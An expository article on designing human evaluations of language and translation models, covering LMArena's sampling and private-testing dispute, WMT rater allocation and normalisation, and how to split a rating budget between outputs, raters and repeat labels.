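LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirmed that the site selected the best models more often, whichever company made them, and gave user experience as the reason. This aim differs from reducing uncertainty, but the two overlap if the main question is which model comes first, because extra battles between leading models help to separate them. The scores of weaker models remain less certain.

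The published rule has since changed. In September 2025, LMArena (2025) stated that a public model's chance of selection rose with its score and the score's uncertainty. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described the chance as "typically uniform", with increases for new or leading models. A later, undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform rule but mentions only general adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and user experience. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20 percent of battles must be between two public models.

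All three versions claim that reweighting the votes, usually by counting votes from rarely sampled pairs more heavily, keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. Reweighting is useful when the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately true, because a model's fitted score then depends partly on which opponents it meets. But it can't make up for too few votes, and heavily weighted votes increase the random error. If a pair has no chance of selection, there are no votes to reweight.

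How a battle starts can bias its votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10 percent of ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models in March 2026, and it has counted these votes since May 2026. In these battles, voters favoured the response on the left, and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

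### Private tests and access to data

Singh and colleagues also criticised private testing, in which a company enters several unreleased versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Meta tested 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Because every score contains random error, the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. The researchers demonstrated this error by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

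LMArena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, which is true, and that any company could test multiple versions. It estimated the advantage of doing so at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would remove it. Singh and colleagues had estimated a gain of 50 to 100 points from a simulation, but LMArena pointed out that they had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. Since September 2025, the leaderboard has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release.

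Sampling also determines how much data each company can collect from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. Training a small model on a mixture with 70 percent Arena data, instead of none, raised its win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test made from Arena prompts. LMArena objected that this test had only 500 prompts and used a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard. Frequent selection may still improve a model's later scores, and reweighting the votes would not correct that.

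LMArena disputed Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9 percent for the share of open models and gave 40.9 percent instead. The 9 percent covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with public weights, which Singh and colleagues count separately, brings their total to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

### What happens when models leave

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its later policies refer to a public list.

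Retiring models can distort the ranking if the prompts change afterwards, as they did on Chatbot Arena. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models, A to D. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on one kind of task but only 20 percent on another. The simulation ran 1,000 battles mostly on the first kind, then 1,000 more in which the second kind gradually took over. When D retired halfway, B's early wins still counted, and B never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. B and C ended up ranked higher, and A and D lower, than in a simulation where all four models stayed.

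The researchers chose the win rates in the simulation, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how large they are on the real leaderboard. The errors come from a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model itself, which gives each model one fixed score. A retired model's old results aren't enough to predict how it would do on new prompts.

Singh and colleagues also warn that removing models can split the comparison graph. Retiring a model doesn't delete its past battles, so existing links remain. The graph would split only if new models were compared only with one another, which is unlikely if each one faces several established models. A more likely result is a chain of generations, in which 2026 models have been compared with 2025 models, and 2025 models with 2024 models. Comparing the newest models with the oldest then has the same problem as comparing the two ends of a path. Keeping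 a few older models in occasional battles would shorten the chain and provide results for them on current prompts.

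## Giving one rater all the outputs for the same input

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on two models at a time, but an organiser who pays raters can have one rater judge every model's output for the same input. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google with machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Their rankings of translation systems were far more repeatable when one rater judged all the translations of a document than when those translations were assigned to raters without constraint.

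### The ratings

The translations came from the 2022 competition of WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. The raters were professional translators who marked each error and noted its type and severity. A formula turned the errors into a penalty score, so lower scores are better. Three raters judged each output, producing nearly 140,000 segment ratings (a segment is usually one sentence).

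| | English-German | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Translation systems | 15 | 13 |
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Segments | 1,315 | 2,037 |
| Raters | 7 | 6 |
| Agreement between two raters on the ranking, one document at a time | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agreement between two raters on the ranking, all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The agreement figures are Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Raters often used the scale differently. Riley and colleagues attribute this mainly to some raters being harsher than others, so one may mark an error as major that another would mark as minor.

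For English-German, the researchers rotated the seven raters through seven sets of documents, so each rater shared work with four others. For English-Chinese, the raters worked in two separate teams of three, and each team rated half the documents. The English-Chinese allocation graph therefore has two disconnected parts, but this does little harm to the ranking because both teams rated all 13 systems.

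### Stable ranking probability

Nobody knows the true ranking of the systems, so Riley and colleagues measured whether a repeated study would give the same ranking. Their measure, stable ranking probability, takes a set of studies with the same design and looks at every ordered pair of them:

```
                                 ordered pairs in which the second study agrees with
                                 every significant difference found by the first
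stable ranking probability  =  ———————————————————————————————————————————————————————
                                 all ordered pairs of studies
```

Suppose the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. The second study agrees if it ranks A above B and C above D by any margin. The order of A and C doesn't matter if the first study found no significant difference between them.

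A pair of studies fails if it has even one reversal. If a study finds ten close but significant differences, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of reappearing, all ten reappear only 60 percent of the time. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because some systems are so far apart that almost any design ranks them correctly, and these easy cases dominate measures such as Kendall's tau.

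A design can score well on this formula by being too noisy to detect anything, because a study that finds no significant differences automatically counts as repeated. This is unlikely to explain the main results, since the researchers tried about a dozen other measures and all favoured the same designs.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. If all raters prefer literal translations, every repetition of the evaluation will favour the systems that produce them. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a design could make rankings more stable but less accurate.

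### Simulating repeated studies

Because every output had three ratings, the researchers could simulate many smaller studies without hiring raters again. For each simulation, they chose some of the documents, assigned their translations to raters according to the design being tested, and looked up the ratings those raters had already given. They ran 50 simulations on each set of documents and compared studies only if they used the same set.

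Two simulated studies will often use some of the same ratings, because each output has only three to choose from. Under an even allocation, about a third of the ratings coincide by chance. Two real studies with different raters would probably agree less, so the simulations are better for comparing the stability of the designs than for estimating how stable each one is.

### Three ways to group the outputs

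Riley and colleagues compared three rules for grouping outputs:

- **Same input:** one rater judges all the systems' translations of a document.
- **One per system:** each rater judges equally many outputs from every system, but these can come from different documents.
- **No grouping:** a rater may get more outputs from some systems than from others.

Compared with no grouping, grouping by input roughly doubled stability for English-German and greatly increased it for English-Chinese, regardless of the number of documents. Balancing the systems without matching the documents produced much of this improvement, but generally not all of it.

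The earlier model of a score, with quality, severity and random error, needs two more terms to explain the difference:

```
score  =  quality of the output
          + rater's severity
          + rater's reaction to the input
          + rater's taste for the system's style
          + random error
```

A rater who is strict about chat messages but relaxed about news is reacting to the input, which affects all translations of a text equally. Liking one system's formal wording is instead a reaction to that system's style.

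Suppose system A's translations of a news article and a chat message both deserve 80 out of 100, and system B's both deserve 76. Rater Q gives exactly these scores. Rater P takes 10 points off every translation of the news article and 20 off every translation of the chat message.

| Grouping | P rates | Q rates | Average of A | Average of B | Rater effects that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same input | A and B on news | A and B on chat | 75 | 71 | Severity, reaction to the input |
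| One per system | A on chat, B on news | A on news, B on chat | 70 | 71 | Severity |
| No grouping | A on both | B on both | 65 | 76 | None |

Only the first allocation recovers the true lead of four points. In the second, P's harshness affects both systems, but P's extra strictness about chat affects only A's output. With many documents assigned at random, these chance imbalances partly average out, so the other two designs become less noisy as a study grows.

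Grouping by input also works without any overlap between raters. In the first row of the table, P and Q never judge the same output, so nobody could work out their severities, but the systems can be ranked without them.

The severities do matter if the aim is to measure how good a translation is. A's average of 75 is five points too low. With a single rater for each text, a low score may reflect a hard text or a harsh rater. Riley and colleagues studied only rankings and don't recommend a design for measuring absolute quality.

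### Equal shares or a few busy raters

None of the three groupings removes the effect of a rater's preference for one system's style. If one person rates most of the outputs, that person's taste largely determines the ranking. This is common because many rating platforms let fast workers take as many tasks as they like. Limiting the number of tasks per rater spreads the work across more people but slows the project.

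Riley and colleagues used normalised entropy to measure how evenly a study spreads its work among raters. It is 1 if all raters do equal shares and 0 if one rater does everything. If two of six raters each do half the work, it is 0.39.

Rankings for English-German were more stable when raters split the work equally, but rankings for English-Chinese were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating.

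The researchers explain this by how much the raters agreed. The English-Chinese raters disagreed more about single documents but agreed more about the overall ranking (0.85 against 0.69), so any one of them judging half the documents would produce much the same ranking as another. When three raters split those documents, each judged fewer of them, and their disagreements were more visible.

Under the noise model, concentrating the work among fewer raters makes the ranking more stable only if each rater's disagreements with the others tend to offset one another across documents. If disagreements about different documents were independent, they would add the same amount of noise however many raters shared the documents. With three raters per team, the disagreements could offset one another by chance.

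The simulation may also have favoured concentration. At the most extreme level of concentration for English-Chinese, one of three raters rates each half of the documents, so there are only nine possible combinations of raters. About one in nine pairs of simulated studies therefore uses almost exactly the same ratings and is nearly certain to agree.

Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement about individual documents. One data set supports this advice and the other contradicts it, so the main reason for equal shares is the risk that one rater's taste will dominate.

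### Standardising each rater's scores

An organiser can also try to remove differences between raters afterwards. The usual method converts each score to a z-score:

```
z  =  (score − rater's average score) / standard deviation of the rater's scores
```

Subtracting each rater's average score removes constant severity. Dividing by the rater's standard deviation makes the scores of a rater who uses the whole scale comparable to those of one who stays near the middle. Grouping outputs by input doesn't correct this difference in spread, so a rater who exaggerates gaps between systems still has more influence on the averages.

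Z-score normalisation helped most in the designs that Riley and colleagues advise against. It made rankings considerably more stable when outputs were not grouped, and for English-Chinese it could make them as stable as in studies grouped by input. It also helped when a few raters did a larger share of the work, but for English-German these studies remained less stable than those with equal shares. The benefit was modest in the recommended design, which groups outputs by input and gives raters equal shares, and for English-German it was very small once a study had many documents.

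Another method gave more weight to raters who found more errors, on the theory that experts often miss errors but rarely invent them. It did little to improve ungrouped studies.

Like any shift to a common average, standardising assumes that all raters received outputs of similar quality. In the earlier example without grouping, where P rates only system A and Q only system B, standardising would give both systems an average of zero. The simulated studies nearly met this assumption because they assigned large numbers of outputs at random.

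### Rankings that depended on the other systems

*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) found that WMT's competitions violated that assumption for several years. Raters scored segments from 0 to 100, and the organisers ranked the systems by average z-score. In the older format, each task contained about 100 separate sentences and almost always included every system. From 2019, many tasks used whole documents so that raters could see each sentence in context. These tasks were the same length as before, so each held only a few documents, often too few to include every system.

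Knowles illustrates the problem with a task of four sentences. If the raw scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0. If a very bad translation replaces one of the 50s, making the scores 0, 25, 50 and 75, the remaining 50 becomes 0.39. If an excellent translation replaces it instead, making the scores 25, 50, 75 and 100, the remaining 50 becomes −0.39. A system therefore gets higher z-scores when the systems it shares tasks with are worse.

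Knowles tested how much this mattered by removing some translations from the real data and re-ranking the remaining systems. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, those systems should have stayed in the same order.

| Translations removed | Rankings that changed, separate sentences | Rankings that changed, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
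| The lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| The highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were swaps between systems of nearly equal quality, but some affected the published conclusions. In the 2020 English-German ranking, Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations step by step without changing any other scores. As those scores fell, one system went from slightly ahead of another to significantly ahead, and then to significantly behind.

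Part of the problem was how the organisers calculated the averages. On one of the two main platforms, the data showed which task each score came from but not which person gave it, so the organisers calculated a separate average and standard deviation for each task of about 100 segments. Calculating them across all of a person's tasks would help, but only if different people still received comparable work.

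The systems also weren't all judged on the same documents. Some documents were easy for nearly every system and others were hard, so a system could rank lower just because it was judged on harder ones. The study by Riley and colleagues doesn't have this problem because it always included every system's translation of a chosen document.

Knowles proposes putting all systems' translations of a document into one task, though reading a dozen versions of the same text may tire raters. Another proposal is to have every rater complete the same calibration task, which would show how harsh each one is. Correcting for harshness this way could fail if raters behave differently when the other translations they rate are better or worse than those in the calibration task.

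### Translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

WMT adopted something close to the calibration task in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that each task took one rater about an hour and included outputs from several systems. For most language pairs, raters marked errors and then gave each segment a score from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). All raters for a language also did the same control task, so that the organisers could model differences in the raters' harshness and reliability.

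The correlation between raters on these control tasks differed greatly between languages. It was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which had three raters, but 0.23 for Chinese, which had 39. The organisers ranked systems by plain average scores and tested the differences with a paired test, which compares two systems on the same segments, instead of the unpaired test used in the 2018 to 2020 competitions. For translation from Czech into German and from English into Czech, a single rater did all the work, so no system could benefit from having a more lenient rater, but that person's taste could still favour some systems.

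In March 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced a new "contrastive" form of human evaluation, in which raters see several translations of the same text at once. The organisers also planned to collect human ratings for nearly all systems through dynamic sampling, without first using automatic scores to drop weak ones (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* (2026) already uses the ratings and reports 102,060 rated items from 48 systems in the released data.

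*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many translations to show together. Professional translators judged English-Japanese translations from nine systems and one human. In every version of the test, the same person judged all the translations of a document, so the experiment measures only the effect of showing them side by side.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Average difference between two raters (points) | Ranking stability |
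|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 0.797 |

Stability in this table is the average correlation between a ranking based on part of the data and one based on all of it, so the figures aren't comparable with stable ranking probability.

The researchers recommend showing raters three translations per screen, which took 31 percent less time per segment than showing one. Raters read the source text less often, but they also marked fewer errors. The time per marked error fell by only 13 percent, so part of the saving may come from less thorough work. With three translations per screen, two raters' scores were closer to each other, but stability barely improved.

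When outputs are shown together, each score also depends slightly on the other outputs on the screen. A translation scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the screen. Because the program chose at random which outputs to show together, the effect should be about equal for all systems over many screens. It would matter more if a program deliberately showed the best systems together, as an adaptive plan might.

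### What carries over to preference labels

Having a rater compare two responses to the same prompt is the smallest version of grouping by input. Projects that collect preference labels this way already have the benefit of grouping, so they can't expect the doubling in stability that Riley and colleagues found.

When developers turn separate scores into preferences, differences in rater severity can distort the result if different raters score the outputs. In Ohashi's simulated classes, severity accounted for 0.33 of the variance of a single score and random error for 0.50. If different raters score the two outputs, the difference between the scores has a variance of about 1.67. If one rater scores both, severity cancels and the variance is 1.00, so the same accuracy takes 40 percent fewer scores.

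A rater who judges all six pairs among four responses reads the prompt only once, which saves time, but all six labels then reflect one person's taste, whereas splitting the pairs among several raters would include more people's tastes. The translation results don't show which option is better for training a reward model, because they measure how reliably raters rank whole systems across many documents, while a reward model has to learn from individual prompts.

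Some projects also ask raters how much better the preferred response is. One rater may write "much better" where another writes "slightly better", and having the same rater compare both responses doesn't cancel this difference. Standardising each rater's answers can correct it if the raters received similar pairs. If one rater received mostly close pairs and another mostly obvious ones, standardising would exaggerate the close differences and shrink the obvious ones, for the same reason that z-scores distorted WMT's rankings.

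The professional translators in these studies knew their task well and had detailed rules for what counts as an error. Raters of chatbot responses often have to decide for themselves whether accuracy, tone or brevity matters most, so differences in taste probably cause more of their disagreement. Giving one rater all the outputs for a prompt doesn't reduce that disagreement, but randomly assigning prompts to many raters keeps one person's taste from dominating the labels on a whole subject.

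## One rating on many outputs or several on few

A developer who can pay for 900 ratings of a model's outputs could buy one rating each for 900 outputs or three each for 300. Rating 900 outputs once gives a more accurate estimate of the model's average quality. Several ratings per output are better when each output needs a reliable score, or when the developer wants to know how much people disagree about it.

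### Estimating a model's average

With a budget of B ratings and K ratings per output, raters can cover B/K outputs. The average score then has two sources of error. The chosen outputs may be better or worse than the model's usual work, and the ratings scatter around each output's true quality. If V_out is the variance in quality between outputs and V_rat is the variance between ratings of the same output, then

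```
variance of the average  =  V_out / (B/K)  +  V_rat / B
                         =  (K × V_out + V_rat) / B
```

Rating an output again reduces the second term as much as rating a new one does, but only new outputs reduce the first term. So K = 1 is the best choice however noisy the raters are, as long as their errors are independent.

Ohashi's simulated classes provide realistic numbers. Qualities spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a variance of 1.33, and a single rating had a variance of 0.83. With 900 ratings, the typical error of the average would be as follows.

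| Ratings per output | Outputs | Typical error | Ratings needed to match one per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.049 | 900 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.073 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | 180 | 0.091 | about 3,100 |

When two models answer the same prompts, V_out is the variance across prompts of the quality gap between them. V_out is often smaller than the variance in quality, because a hard prompt lowers both models' scores. If one model were better by the same margin on every prompt, V_out would be zero and K would make no difference.

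The formula assumes that new outputs are free, which is nearly true of a language model's responses but not of prompts that an expert has to write. If each new output costs c times as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per output is K = √(c × V_rat / V_out). With Ohashi's variances and c = 4, this is about 1.6, and two ratings per output are slightly better than one. If the set of test prompts is fixed, then once every output has a rating, any further ratings must be repeats.

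With one rating per output, raters have no outputs in common, so nobody can correct for their severity afterwards and the allocation has to balance it in advance. The formula doesn't include this disadvantage. A small pilot with two ratings per output is still useful, because half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates V_rat.

### Translations rated once or twice

Riley and colleagues used their translation ratings to compare studies with one rater per output to studies with two raters per output and half as many documents, so the total number of ratings was the same. Using one rater per output gave consistently more stable rankings of the translation systems for both language pairs.

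For this comparison, the researchers changed their simulation to draw a new set of documents for every simulated study. The simulated studies all drew on the same real ratings, so if they had also used the same documents, two double-rated studies would have shared twice as many ratings as two single-rated ones and looked more stable for that reason alone. Double-rated studies had half as many documents, so with new draws they were half as likely to share any given one, which cancelled this advantage.

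The researchers recommend one rating per output but warn that this may not hold for tasks with noisier raters. Under the formula, noisier raters shrink the advantage of single rating but do not reverse it. If V_rat were ten times V_out, using two ratings per output would require only 9 percent more ratings in total than using one to reach the same accuracy.

### When each output needs its own score

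A teacher who returns grades can't rely on errors averaging out across the class. The variance of one output's average score is V_rat/K, which doesn't depend on how many other outputs the raters judge. With Ohashi's figure of 0.83 for V_rat, reducing the typical error to 0.3 points takes ten ratings. For translations scored by crowd workers, a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, cited by Riley and colleagues, concluded that an item needs at least 15 ratings for its score to correlate well with the true score.

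If the budget is too small for that, it is still usually better to spread the ratings than to judge a few outputs thoroughly and leave the rest unrated. The best guess for an unrated output is the overall average, which has an expected squared error of V_out. Each rating improves the guess, but by less than the one before:

| Ratings of an output | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
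| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.23 |

The estimates here combine the ratings with the known average and variance of the class. If 300 outputs get one rating each, the average squared error is 0.51. If 100 of them get three ratings each and the other 200 get none, it is 0.97.

In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tested a similar choice on three collections of conversations in which three raters had labelled the emotion in each utterance. A program used some of the labels for one utterance to predict how the three raters would label the next. The researchers compared spreading the labels evenly across utterances with giving some utterances all three labels and the others none. They repeated the comparison with averages of 0.5 to 2.5 labels per utterance.

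Spreading the labels gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of collection and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. With an average of one label per utterance, spreading them raised the typical probability that the program assigned to the actual labels by 41, 28 and 4 percent in the three collections. With an average of 2.5, when the concentrated plan left only a sixth of the utterances unlabelled, the gains were 12, 9 and 3 percent.

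Wen and colleagues also tested how well some raters' labels predicted another rater's label for the same utterance, because predicting the next utterance is different from scoring the current one. The second label improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first. This supports spreading the first labels widely, but the main test compared an even spread only with an extreme alternative, and Wen and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for every project.

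They also tried giving more labels to the utterances where a program predicted they would help most. This allocation did better than the even spread at all five budgets in two of the collections. In the third, its estimates were worse at every budget, and significantly worse at one label per utterance, because the available information barely predicted which utterances would benefit. Simple rules that prioritized uncertain cases were unreliable and sometimes did much worse than the even spread.

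### When the spread of opinion matters

With one rating per output, researchers can't tell whether people disagree about each output or agree about each one but judge some outputs differently from others. Suppose raters judge 100 comments as offensive or not. In one set, 60 percent of people find each comment offensive. In another, everyone agrees that 60 of the comments are offensive and 40 are not. With one rating per comment, both sets produce about 60 "offensive" labels. With two, the raters disagree on about 48 comments in the first set and none in the second.

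Two ratings per comment are enough to measure the overall level of disagreement, but not to measure how raters split on a particular comment. If the true split is 60 to 40, the estimated percentage has a typical error of 22 percentage points with five ratings and 5 percentage points with 100 ratings.

These errors matter when a developer tests whether a model can predict human ratings, as a reward model or a safety classifier must. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated such tests using the patterns of ratings in real data sets. One was a Stanford collection of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. The researchers compared an ideal model, whose responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings, with a slightly distorted version. Each item had K human ratings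 and K responses from each model. They then calculated how easily a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting more ratings per item made the difference between models easier to detect when the metric was mean absolute error. This metric is the distance between a model's average response and the average human rating for each item, averaged across items. As many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

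The reason is that rating noise makes even a perfect model look wrong. Suppose the true average rating is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the better model also averages 0.50 and the worse one averages 0.55. If individual responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected distances are:

| Ratings per item | Better model | Worse model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.004 |
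| 25 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.028 |

With one rating per item, noise reduces the measured difference from its true value of 0.05 to 0.004, and rating more items only makes the estimate of 0.004 more precise. At a fixed budget, going from 1 to 100 ratings per item makes the measured difference eight times larger, while its random error grows by only about half. An average of plain scores doesn't have this problem because ratings that are too high offset ratings that are too low, whereas absolute error counts both as distance.

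Homan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for a measure that counts how often one model is closer than the other to the average human rating. Small changes in the ratings often don't change which model is closer on an item, so rating more items helped more than collecting more ratings per item.

The follow-up *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to five data sets with categories instead of numerical scores. Again, adding ratings per item generally made tests more reliable than adding items did. A total of no more than 1,000 ratings could be enough if each item had more than ten. The earlier simulations had suggested 25,000 to 50,000 ratings for absolute error, but these totals depend heavily on how much the two models differ. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents the newer method as a guide for planning benchmarks.

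Wen and colleagues also predicted the spread of opinion, yet they found that collecting fewer labels on each of more utterances worked better. They scored predictions for every utterance, so poor predictions for unlabeled utterances counted against concentrating labels on a few. Homan and colleagues instead tested fewer items when each had more ratings, which made the test smaller but didn't add bad predictions to the result.

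The simulations by Homan and colleagues may overstate the benefit of repeat ratings, because they distort the worse model's responses across all items. The gap between the models therefore varies little from item to item, and a few items represent the rest fairly well. Real models can perform equally well on most prompts but very differently on a few kinds, such as legal questions or long calculations. A test with few prompts could miss those kinds.

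### When a few raters supply all the labels

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In most projects each rater judges many outputs, and their habits affect all of them. If R raters share the work equally, the variance of an average score has a third term:

```
variance of the average  =  V_out / number of outputs
                            +  V_error / number of ratings
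                            +  V_rater / R
```

V_rat is the sum of V_rater, the variance in severity between raters, and V_error, the remaining random error. In Ohashi's classes, severity accounts for 0.33 and random error for 0.50. The following plans all use 1,000 ratings.

| Raters | Outputs | Ratings per output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 0.21 |
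| 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.07 |

Having 20 people judge the same 50 outputs is much better than having one person judge 1,000. Most of the improvement comes from having more raters rather than from repeating ratings, since the same 20 people do better still if they divide 1,000 outputs among themselves. When every rater judges both of the models being compared, differences in how severely they rate cancel out, and V_rater measures how much raters differ in their liking for one model's style.

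In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a simulation keeps track of who gave each rating. They used the Stanford comments and DICES, a set of 350 conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. One version of the simulation drew raters separately for every item. The other kept the same raters across all the DICES conversations, or across each batch of 20 Stanford comments. To simulate the worse model, they altered 30 percent of its responses at random.

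The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that produced a significant difference, and the best number of ratings per item at that total.

| Data | Measure | Raters drawn separately: total, per item | Same raters kept: total, per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Absolute error | 1,000, 40 | 1,000, 100 |
| DICES | Accuracy | 5,000, 40 | 5,000, 40 |
| Stanford | Absolute error | 500, 9 | 1,000, 20 |
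| Stanford | Accuracy | 500, 1 | 2,500, 1 |

Absolute error compares the whole distribution of a model's labels with the human distribution, while accuracy compares only the most common label. Keeping the same raters increased the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 for absolute error on DICES, and it increased the total number of ratings needed for both measures in the Stanford data. It also made smaller differences harder to detect. With 20 percent of responses altered, the difference in accuracy on DICES was not significant at any total up to 50,000 ratings, whereas 25,000 were enough when the program drew raters separately.

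When the program keeps the same raters for every DICES conversation, K is both the number of ratings per conversation and the total number of raters. K = 1 then means that one person rates everything, as in the first row of the earlier table. The simulation didn't test dividing the conversations among many raters, which is the natural way to use one rating per output, so these results don't show that 100 people have to judge the same conversation.

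The exact values of 40 and 100 are also uncertain. Above ten, the program tested only multiples of 20, and each estimate came from 1,000 repetitions, so neighbouring values could easily swap ranks. The Stanford data contain answers from only five people for each comment, so a setting of 20 ratings per comment reuses those answers.

With the same Stanford comments and raters, the best number of ratings per item (K) was 20 for absolute error but 1 for accuracy, so the choice of measure alone can reverse the recommendation. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average scores, for which repeat ratings are the least useful, so their advice is compatible with these results. The best K for a given measure also depends on the data. Homan and colleagues had found that rating more items works better when counting the items on which one model was closer, but the best K for that count was 4 on the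 Stanford comments and 100 on DICES.

### Labels for training

When labels are used to train a model, the best allocation depends on whether the model learns more from new examples or from more accurate labels. Homan and colleagues cite two earlier papers on this choice. Sheng and colleagues (2008) examined when repeat labels improve a model, while Lin and colleagues (2014) argued that collecting new examples with one label each is more valuable.

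A rough calculation supports single labels when errors are random. If a yes-or-no label is right with probability p, it is worth about (2p − 1)² of a perfect label for training, the same quantity that measures a crowd's quality in the theory of message passing. Suppose each rater is right 70 percent of the time and the developer can buy 30,000 ratings:

| Ratings per pair | Pairs | Accuracy of majority vote | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
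|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 70% | 4,800 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 78% | 3,200 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 84% | 2,700 |

For the same total number of labels, collecting one per pair is worth about 1.5 times as much as collecting three per pair. When raters are right 90 percent of the time, the ratio rises to 2.2, because voting improves accurate labels less.

Similarly, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that, for models trained with their method, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times if the raters' quality is above a threshold. They tested the method on two image datasets, ImageNet with simulated raters and MS-COCO with real crowd labels.

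Their method can also estimate the reliability of raters who never label the same example. It trains a model on everyone's labels, measures how often each rater disagrees with the model's predictions, and retrains the model to account for each rater's reliability. The model's predictions replace the shared examples that message passing needs. Like message passing, the method can score raters as reliable because they share the majority's taste.

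A reward model can be trained on repeat ratings without reducing them to a majority vote. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, if three of four raters prefer output X to output Y, a soft label of 0.75 with four times the usual weight has the same effect as four separate labels, three for X and one for Y. Repeats therefore do no harm in themselves, but the same four ratings could have covered four different pairs. A reward model that must also predict how much people disagree needs repeats on at least some pairs, for the same reason as in the example of the offensive comments.

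Some preference labels can't have repeats at all. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who choose between two responses to their own questions, which the company can't easily send to other people. Their method takes the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. A user who clicks at random will choose the stronger model half the time, while an attentive user will choose it more often:

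```
probability of choosing the stronger model  =  1/2 + attentiveness × (μ − 1/2)
```

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 70 times in 100 and one who clicks at random about 50 times, a clear difference. After 20 choices the expected counts are 14 and 10, and chance could easily hide the difference. The method also needs an outside estimate of μ, because a user who chooses the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or mostly careless with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few dozen examples. Users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style would still look inattentive.

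Neither Khetan and colleagues nor Cai and Li tested how best to divide a fixed labeling budget when training a reward model. A direct test would be to train one reward model on, say, 30,000 pairs with one label each and another on 10,000 pairs with three, then compare them on the same new pairs. This would show whether single labels still have an advantage when raters share tastes and some comparisons are unclear, which the rough calculation ignores.

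The best number of ratings per pair for evaluating a finished reward model depends on whether the developer wants to rank models or measure their accuracy. Suppose two reward models pick the better response 90 and 80 percent of the time. Measured against single labels that are right 70 percent of the time, they would score 66 and 62 percent. The order is correct, but both figures are far too low. Measured against majority votes of three raters, they would score about 73 and 67 percent, closer to their true accuracy. For the same money, though, single labels would cover three times as many pairs and separate the two models more reliably.

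## How preference datasets for language models allocate raters

OpenAI usually paid for one label per comparison in its early preference datasets. Nvidia has paid for at least three, which gives more ratings per output but covers fewer outputs for the same budget. Both companies' papers describe how they hired and checked raters, but give much less detail about who judged which outputs and what happened when a rater stopped working.

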